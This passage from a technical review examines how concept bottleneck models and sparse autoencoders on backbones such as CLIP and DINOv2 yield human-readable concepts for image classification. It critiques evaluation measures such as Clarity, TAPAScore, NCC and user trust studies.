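| Post-hoc CBM, an earlier method based on CLIP | 55.5% | 52 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

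The most accurate model had one of the lowest Clarity scores. It activated about 51 attributes per photograph, but only about eight of them were present. Choosing attributes at random would give a precision of about 0.10, since roughly a tenth of the attributes are present in a typical photograph. Post-hoc CBM's precision was barely higher, though Panousis and Marcos note that some of these methods were designed for much longer concept lists.

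The clearest comparison is between the two models with the probability-based gate. Their accuracy differs by about one point, but the one trained on human labels has three times the precision. Training the gate to predict species can teach it to switch on any attributes that help with the prediction, whether or not they are visible. Panousis and Marcos call this freedom "flexibility" and treat low precision as a sign of something like leakage. NEC and NCC would not reveal the problem, because they count the concepts behind a decision without checking whether those concepts are correct.

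The precision term in Clarity ignores attributes that the model misses, so a model that activated one obvious attribute per image could score almost perfectly on both precision and sparsity. Panousis and Marcos accept this, since a useful explanation doesn't have to be complete. Clarity also includes accuracy, so a better classifier can outrank a model whose active concepts are more often correct. The model without a learned gate had the highest precision in the table but a reported Clarity of only 0.63. Applying the formula to its listed values gives 0.71, which would make it almost equal to the top-scoring model.

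A more basic limit is that Clarity needs human labels for every concept, and methods that discover concepts automatically exist largely because such labels are missing. Panousis and Marcos suggest substitutes, such as editing images to see whether a score changes, but have not tested them.

### Does the explanation help a person?

Panousis and Marcos also ran a study with 50 participants. Each saw 30 images, along with the concepts a model had activated and how much each concept contributed to the prediction. Participants did not see the prediction and had to judge from the concepts whether it was right, on a five-point scale from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". The researchers converted the answers to numbers from −2 to 2 and called each model's average its trust score.

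This task is closer to real use than rating a set of top images, because the explanation belongs to a particular prediction, which may be wrong. Papers often illustrate their methods with explanations of correct predictions, as De Santis and colleagues mostly do for LCBM. Such examples omit the cases where a user most needs the explanation.

Trust scores correlated strongly with some measures and not with others:

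| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean of the three quantities | 0.97 |
| Precision alone | 0.94 |
| Ordinary average of the three quantities | 0.91 |
| Sparsity alone | 0.63 |
| Accuracy alone | −0.47 |

Panousis and Marcos conclude that Clarity reflects human trust better than its parts do. But the published p-values imply that each correlation rests on only eight data points, presumably one per model, so a difference between correlations of 0.97 and 0.94 means very little. Leaving sparsity out of Clarity gave the same correlation of 0.97, so the study does not show that sparsity matters to people. Precision may explain most of the result, because participants could see whether the listed concepts were in the image.

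An explanation helps if it makes people more confident about correct predictions and less confident about wrong ones. The trust score averages over correct and wrong predictions, so a model whose explanations always look convincing would score high even if nobody could spot its mistakes. The negative correlation between trust and accuracy is a reason for caution. It could easily be chance with only eight models, but it doesn't show that participants trusted the models that deserved it.

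The participants' answers could show whether the explanations helped them. If people gave higher ratings when the model was right than when it was wrong, the explanations helped. If the ratings were about the same, the explanations only changed how trustworthy the model seemed overall.

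## How the backbone changes the discovered concepts

Replacing a bird classifier's backbone and rerunning concept discovery can remove "striped belly" from the list of concepts. The new backbone may not encode stripes at all, or may encode them only in a mixture with other features, so that no single direction represents them. It may have a clean direction for stripes that lies far from the words "striped belly" in the text encoder's space, in which case the concept is still there under another name. Training on species labels may also be the cause, because it rewards features that identify the whole species and does little to keep stripes separate.

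These problems need different fixes. A better SAE cannot recover stripes if the backbone does not encode them, and a better vocabulary helps only if there is a clean direction for the concept. Published comparisons usually change more than one of the backbone, SAE and vocabulary at once. Most also report classification accuracy, which can rise without any concept becoming clearer.

### One method on two backbones

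De Santis and colleagues tested DN-CBM, which uses SAE units as concepts, with two versions of CLIP that OpenAI trained on the same images and texts. One is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 38 million weights. The other is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights. It divides an image into patches and combines them using attention. The table shows DN-CBM's accuracy at an NCC of 5, which means that an average of five concepts cover 95% of a decision. The average accuracy over NCCs from 5 to 30 is in brackets.

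| Dataset | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 38.2% (49.0%) | 48.1% (66.2%) |
| Skin lesions, balanced accuracy | 39.9% (52.9%) | 42.5% (53.6%) |
| ImageNet | 46.7% (57.2%) | 60.2% (70.0%) |

The transformer was about 10 points better than the ResNet on the birds and 13.5 on ImageNet, but less than 3 points better on the skin lesions. The ResNet's dictionary is larger, with 8,192 concepts compared with 4,096 for the transformer, because each SAE has eight times as many units as the embedding has dimensions.

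Part of the gain on ImageNet comes from what the transformer encodes. Rao and colleagues ran DN-CBM on three CLIP backbones without limiting the number of contributing concepts. The table compares its results with those of a linear classifier on the same backbone's features, which are in brackets.

| Backbone | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 72.9% (73.3%) | 53.5% (53.4%) | 87.6% (88.7%) | 67.5% (70.3%) |
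| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.5% (80.2%) | 55.1% (55.1%) | 96.0% (96.2%) | 82.1% (83.1%) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.6% (83.9%) | 55.6% (55.6%) | 98.1% (98.0%) | 86.0% (87.5%) |

DN-CBM's accuracy closely follows the linear classifier's. On ImageNet, moving from the ResNet to ViT-B/16 added 6.6 points to DN-CBM and 6.9 to the linear classifier. So with no limit on concepts, DN-CBM retains the better backbone's extra information about the classes.

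At an NCC of 5, the same change of backbone added about twice as much. The two figures come from different teams, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the transformer's class information also fits into fewer SAE units. This could be due to the transformer's features or to the smaller dictionary, which has less room to split a concept such as "tree" across several units.

### Why M-CBM's lead mixes method and backbone

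At an NCC of 5, M-CBM was 35.5 points more accurate than DN-CBM with the ResNet on the birds and 12 points more accurate than DN-CBM with the transformer on ImageNet. De Santis and colleagues suggest that a few general CLIP concepts may not be enough to predict a class. But the two systems have little in common beyond the use of an SAE:

| On the bird dataset | DN-CBM | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | CLIP, with 38 or 86 million weights | ResNet-18 trained on bird species, with 12 million weights |
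| Images used to train the SAE | CC3M's web images | The bird photographs |
| Number of concepts | 8,192 or 4,096 | 278 |
| Source of the final concept scores | SAE units | A new layer trained on GPT-4.1's labels |

Missing information in CLIP explains little of the difference. On the birds, *Concepts from Representations* reports 72.1% accuracy for a linear classifier on the features of CLIP's ResNet-50. DN-CBM reached 68.4% with no limit on the number of contributing concepts, and M-CBM's black-box model reached 76.7%. On ImageNet, however, a linear classifier on CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 80.2%, about 4 points above M-CBM's black-box model. DN-CBM fell behind only when each decision had to rely on a few concepts.

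A small calculation shows how two backbones can contain the same information and still differ in this way. Take two equally common species and $n$ independent concepts, each of which separates the species' average scores by $\delta$ standard deviations. If the scores follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt n}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

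| Backbone | Accuracy with all concepts | Accuracy with five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weak concepts, $\delta=0.5$ | 87% | 71% |
| 5 strong concepts, $\delta=1$ | 87% | 87% |

Training on the task pushes a network towards the second kind of backbone, because the last layer uses one direction for each species and training rewards features that line up with those directions. The SAEs that De Santis and colleagues trained are consistent with this. An average of 7.7 of the 512 units were active for a bird photograph, and the reconstructed features kept about 98% of the network's accuracy. On ImageNet, an average of 39 of the 8,192 units were active, and the reconstructions kept about 97%. The test images came from the original training sets, so the public networks had probably been trained on them, and the figures might be somewhat worse on new images.

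De Santis and colleagues ran M-CBM and Label-free CBM on the same task-trained networks, so M-CBM's lead at an NCC of 5, which was 15.6 points on the birds and 10 on ImageNet, cannot come from a better backbone. Despite its weaker concept layer, Label-free CBM beat DN-CBM on both datasets, by 2 points on ImageNet and 10 on the birds when DN-CBM used the transformer. Task training may account for much of this gap, though Label-free CBM also starts with a concept list written for the classes.

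M-CBM has not been tested on a frozen CLIP backbone, but it could be, since the SAE and the new concept layer need only a feature vector for each image. If M-CBM kept most of its accuracy, its advantage over DN-CBM would be due to its labelling and retraining, whereas a fall to DN-CBM's level would mean the advantage came from the task-trained backbone.

Higher accuracy would not make the task-trained backbone a better source of concepts. A network trained only to classify bird species can discard information that doesn't help it tell them apart, and its compact directions may detect species instead of parts and colours. CLIP was trained to match images with many kinds of text, and representing a branch, a reflection or the number of birds can help with that even when the species labels don't depend on them.

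### What DN-CBM finds on three CLIP backbones

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether the concepts themselves improve. Rao and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of their three backbones and showed the images that most strongly activate some of the units.

With the ResNet-50, a unit named "column" fires for tall, narrow things, including a rocket and a stretched truck. With ViT-B/16, "pupil" fires for the eyes of people, other mammals and insects. In CIFAR-10, which has few visible eyes, the same unit's top images include a wheel. With ViT-L/14, "conversation" fires for people facing each other and for telephones and megaphones. "Bros", from the same backbone, fires for two of almost anything side by side, including dogs, rats and cats.

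These examples are weak evidence for the apparent progression from shapes to social situations as the backbone grows, because Rao and colleagues chose which units to show. The ResNet also has units for "asleep" and "smiling", and the largest backbone has one for "rainbow" that fires for colourful birds. A larger backbone still needs a good vocabulary. The unit called "bros" appears to detect pairs, so its name would mislead anyone who read it without the images.

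The only human ratings, from 22 people, cover 15 SAE units on the ResNet, so they cannot rank the three backbones.

All three backbones also learned from images and text from the internet, where some things usually appear together. With the ResNet, DN-CBM misclassified an indoor bus station as an airport terminal partly because the concept "plane" was active, although the photograph showed no plane. With one of the transformers, it classified a football field correctly, but "districts" was among the concepts that contributed to the prediction. Rao and colleagues expect false associations in CLIP to persist in the extracted concepts. A larger version of CLIP trained on the same image-text pairs could share many of these associations.

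The subject of a photograph may matter as much as the size of the backbone. De Santis and colleagues show three explanations from DN-CBM with ViT-B/16. For a photograph of a bridegroom, the main concepts were "bridal", "couple" and the misspelled "bejing", followed by "suits" and "parties". For a great grey shrike, which the model mistook for a different bird, they were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". The model correctly identified a melanoma, but the top two concepts were "magnesium" and "ted".

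The dictionary and the naming rule were the same in all three cases. CC3M presumably contains many weddings and very few close-ups of moles, so an SAE trained on it was unlikely to find directions that distinguish skin lesions. De Santis and colleagues chose these photographs to compare methods, so the photographs are not evidence of how often such explanations occur. The examples still show that "CLIP concepts" is too broad a description, because a backbone may have useful features for lesions that an SAE trained on web images never isolates.

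### Concepts taken from a different encoder

If each backbone has its own set of useful concepts, concepts that work well for one backbone should work less well for another. *Concepts from Representations* tests this with PCBM-ReD, which finds directions in an image encoder, uses language models to turn them into phrases, and then reconstructs CLIP's image embeddings from those phrases.

The same encoder usually supplies both the directions and the embeddings. The paper tested taking the phrases from one encoder and using another for the classifier. Average accuracy across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset was lower than when the encoders matched. The paper concludes that concepts should fit what the image encoder can represent.

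The encoder affects the phrases only indirectly, by selecting the images that the language models describe. If one encoder groups birds by beak shape and another by overall colour, the same photographs lead to different phrases. The test therefore suggests that some of the encoder's influence remains after two rounds of description by language models.

But one encoder might simply produce better phrases than the other, for every backbone. Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy with embeddings from backbone $i$ and phrases from backbone $j$. The benefit of matching them is

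$$M=\tfrac12\bigl[(a_{AA}-a_{AB})+(a_{BB}-a_{BA})\bigr].$$

Suppose the phrases from encoder $A$ add 2 points whichever backbone uses them. The first difference is then $+2$ and the second is $-2$, so $M$ is zero even though backbone $A$ does worse with the other encoder's phrases. The case for matching is convincing only if each backbone does best with its own phrases.

The test also measures accuracy, not whether the phrases are good descriptions, and PCBM-ReD's main results show that accuracy is a poor guide to description quality. On the same three datasets, replacing CLIP's ResNet-50 with its ViT-L/14 raised PCBM-ReD's average accuracy from 76.9% to 90.0%, but a linear classifier with no concepts improved almost as much, from 77.0% to 90.0%.

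The paper's user study, in which 39 volunteers rated explanations, compared ways of creating concepts rather than backbones. The volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's concepts higher than LaBo's on most of the five datasets but lower on food. The paper suggests that the language model struggled to describe a cooked dish without naming it. Poor food concepts may therefore come from the language model, even when the backbone separates the dishes well.

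### CLIP compared with DINOv2

DINOv2 was trained on images alone, so comparing it with CLIP could show whether training on captions makes features easier to split into human concepts. Most methods in this field can't make that comparison fairly because they need CLIP's text encoder to name or score the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* doesn't need the text encoder for either step of its evaluation. It matches SAE units to human labels, then uses its TAPAScore to check whether the units respond when an edit changes the labelled attribute.

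The study trained the same types of SAE on both backbones, with the same photographs and dictionary sizes. The labels and edited images were also the same, so errors in the edits are less likely to favour one backbone.

However, CLIP and DINOv2 differ in much more than whether they were trained with captions. The study used a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, and the smallest version of DINOv2, ViT-S/14, which has less than a tenth as many weights. The two models also learned from different images.

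The same number of SAE units also makes a larger dictionary relative to DINOv2's feature vector than to CLIP's. The small DINOv2 represents an image with 384 numbers and the large CLIP with at least 768, so a dictionary of 512 units has more units than DINOv2's vector has dimensions, but fewer than CLIP's has. At 4,096 units, the largest size tested, the dictionary is more than ten times the size of DINOv2's vector and at most about five times the size of CLIP's.

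If alignment falls less for DINOv2 as the dictionary grows, the difference is hard to interpret. At equal numbers of units, DINOv2 has the larger dictionary relative to its features, so one might expect its alignment to fall more. A smaller fall could mean that its features split more cleanly or that there was less alignment to lose. For example, if the TAPAScore fell from 0.6 to 0.3 with one backbone and from 0.2 to 0.1 with another, the second fall would be only a third as large, but both scores would have halved, and the first backbone would still have the better-aligned concepts at every size.

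The type of SAE can change the results even when the backbone stays the same. On CLIP's features for the birds, TAPAScore fell most sharply for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest scores for each image. For JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each unit, it stayed roughly level when up to three units could match an attribute. On everyday scenes, an SAE with nested dictionaries kept improving up to 2,048 units. A difference between two backbones is therefore weak evidence of a backbone effect unless it appears with several types of SAE.

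The study's attribute classifiers, trained directly on the embeddings, help distinguish what a backbone encodes from how well its features separate into concepts. If a backbone has good attribute classifiers but poor SAE concepts, as CLIP does for the birds, it needs a better dictionary. If it does badly on both, it may lack the information.

### Does Clarity's result conflict with these findings?

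Panousis and Marcos tested the Clarity score and found that the choice of backbone had only a modest effect on precision, the share of active concepts that are present according to human labels. This seems at first to conflict with DN-CBM's gain of 10 points or more from a better backbone.

DN-CBM's gain is in classification accuracy, whereas precision measures whether the concepts in the explanation are true of the image. Accuracy and precision can move in opposite directions, as they did for the two gated CLIP models in the Clarity tests. When a backbone separates species better, the classifier can identify the right one using whatever attributes its gate switches on, even if they aren't visible in the image.

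Panousis and Marcos gave their models the same 312 bird attributes throughout, whereas DN-CBM's dictionary comes from the backbone. In Panousis and Marcos's models, a new backbone could change the scores but not the list of concepts, so their result cannot show whether an SAE on the new backbone would find different concepts.

DN-CBM's higher accuracy does not conflict with Clarity's result, which is a good reason not to take that accuracy as proof that DN-CBM's concepts became more truthful. Clarity's result may also show where the problem is. If attribute classifiers trained on human labels can find bird parts in CLIP's embeddings but CLIP's similarities to phrases cannot, the weak step is matching images to words. A backbone with better image features would then improve precision only a little unless it also matched images to words better.

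If larger backbones produce cleaner concepts, their SAE units should respond more precisely to edited attributes. A test that found large gains in accuracy but none in TAPAScore would support the more pessimistic reading of DN-CBM's results.

### Training the backbone to be sparse

The comparisons so far use existing backbones without modifying them. Sparse CLIP instead trains CLIP to produce sparse embeddings, without adding an SAE afterwards.

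Ordinary CLIP training gives the individual numbers in an embedding no reason to mean anything. If an orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates every image embedding $u$ and every text embedding $t$, then

$$(Qu)\cdot(Qt)=u\cdot t .$$

Rotating the axes of the embedding space changes neither the similarities nor the training loss. Requiring most entries to be zero makes the choice of axes matter. For example, the embedding $(1,0)$ has one nonzero entry, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71,0.71)$, which has two. Training then favours axes along which each image needs only a few nonzero entries, and those entries can serve as candidate concepts.

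Sparse CLIP's training addresses feature splitting in the backbone itself, but an axis could still represent a combination such as "bird on a branch". The training also changes what the backbone encodes. If Sparse CLIP gives better concepts than ordinary CLIP with an SAE, the improvement could come from its axes or from different information in its embeddings. Comparing attribute classifiers trained on each set of embeddings would help distinguish these explanations.

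### Fitting the dictionary to the task

AnyBottle leaves the backbone frozen but can fine-tune the SAE to preserve the predictions of a black-box teacher. A standard SAE minimises reconstruction error, which weights each part of a feature vector by its size, regardless of its importance for the task.

Suppose a photograph of a mole has the features $(3, 0.2)$, where the first number measures skin tone and the second an irregular border. Leaving out the border adds only $0.2^2=0.04$ to the squared error, while leaving out the skin tone adds 9. But if the teacher's melanoma score is ten times the second number, leaving out the border lowers that score from 2 to 0. Training an SAE to preserve the teacher's predictions as well as the features therefore strongly favors keeping a unit for the border.

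The same backbone can give different concepts for different tasks and even for different teachers. This is useful for skin lesions, which a general image collection may hardly cover. But the dictionary can also end up containing the teacher's shortcuts.

Fine-tuning the SAE has limits because its dictionary can only recombine features from the backbone. Even with a fine-tuned SAE, AnyBottle needed hundreds of concepts for the skin lesions.

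### Do larger language models have clearer concepts?

Guide Labs reports that interpretability rises with scale in language models with its concept module, based on its own tests of models smaller than Steerling-8B.

It evaluates such models mainly by the share of each prediction that passes through the concepts and by automatic ratings of how well the concepts fit the words they promote. That share could be higher in a larger model even if none of its concepts were easier to understand.

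The result is also weak evidence about ordinary backbones. Guide Labs trains the concept module together with the rest of the model, using labels and losses meant to make the module work. A larger model may simply be better at satisfying those losses. When an SAE is added to a finished language model, the model has not been trained this way, and a larger one may contain more features that are harder to separate. One could test this by training SAEs on several sizes of the same ordinary language model and checking whether descriptions of the units predict their activity on new texts.

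### Changing only the backbone

A controlled comparison would start with two backbones of the same architecture and size, trained on the same images, one with captions and one without. Fine-tuning a copy of each on bird species would show the effect of task training. The SAEs would all train on one image collection, and the same multimodal language model would name their units from images, so that the backbone without a text encoder would not be at a disadvantage.

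SAE settings complicate comparisons between backbones. De Santis and colleagues found no single configuration that worked for all their datasets and backbones, and their dictionaries ranged from a quarter to four times the length of the feature vector. Using identical settings could therefore favour one backbone by accident. It would be fairer to tune each SAE by the same rule and with the same effort, then compare them with the same number of units and the same average number of active units.

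Each backbone would also need several SAEs with different random starting weights, because some concepts may change even when the backbone does not. One way to compare two dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with $m$ units each is to run both on the same images and compute

$$s(A,B)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_k\,\mathrm{corr}\bigl(u_j^A,u_k^B\bigr),$$

where $u_j^A$ lists the activity of unit $j$ in dictionary $A$ over those images. If two SAEs on the same backbone have an average similarity of 0.70 and SAEs on different backbones have 0.62, only the difference of 0.08 is evidence of an effect of the backbone. Without the repeated runs, someone might attribute all the disagreement between the dictionaries to it.

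Each influence would have its own test. Classifiers trained on human labels would measure what the backbone encodes. The gap between these classifiers and the SAE units, together with TAPAScore, would show how well the SAE separates the features. Checking the concept names on new images would test the link with language, and comparing each backbone with its fine-tuned copy would isolate the effect of task training. Finally, accuracy at a fixed NCC would show whether the concepts are useful.

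The published tests each meet some of these conditions:

| Test | What stays the same | What else changes | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM on CLIP backbones (Rao and colleagues) | CLIP's training pairs, SAE images, naming rule | Architecture, size, length of the embedding | Accuracy, selected example images |
| DN-CBM at a fixed NCC (De Santis and colleagues) | The same, plus the number of contributing concepts | Architecture, size, number of SAE units | Accuracy |
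| Phrases from another encoder (*Concepts from Representations*) | Method of selecting and scoring phrases | The pool of phrases | Accuracy |
| CLIP and DINOv2 (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*) | SAE types, dictionary sizes, photographs, human labels | Size, training images, training method | Match with labels, response to edits |

The comparison of CLIP with DINOv2 uses the best measures of concept quality, but its backbones are the least alike. Rao and colleagues' two transformers are much better matched. They share a basic architecture, a training method and a set of training pairs, and differ mainly in size. Applying the human labels and edited photographs to SAEs on those two transformers would be a fairly easy way to test whether a larger CLIP has clearer concepts or only more accurate predictions.
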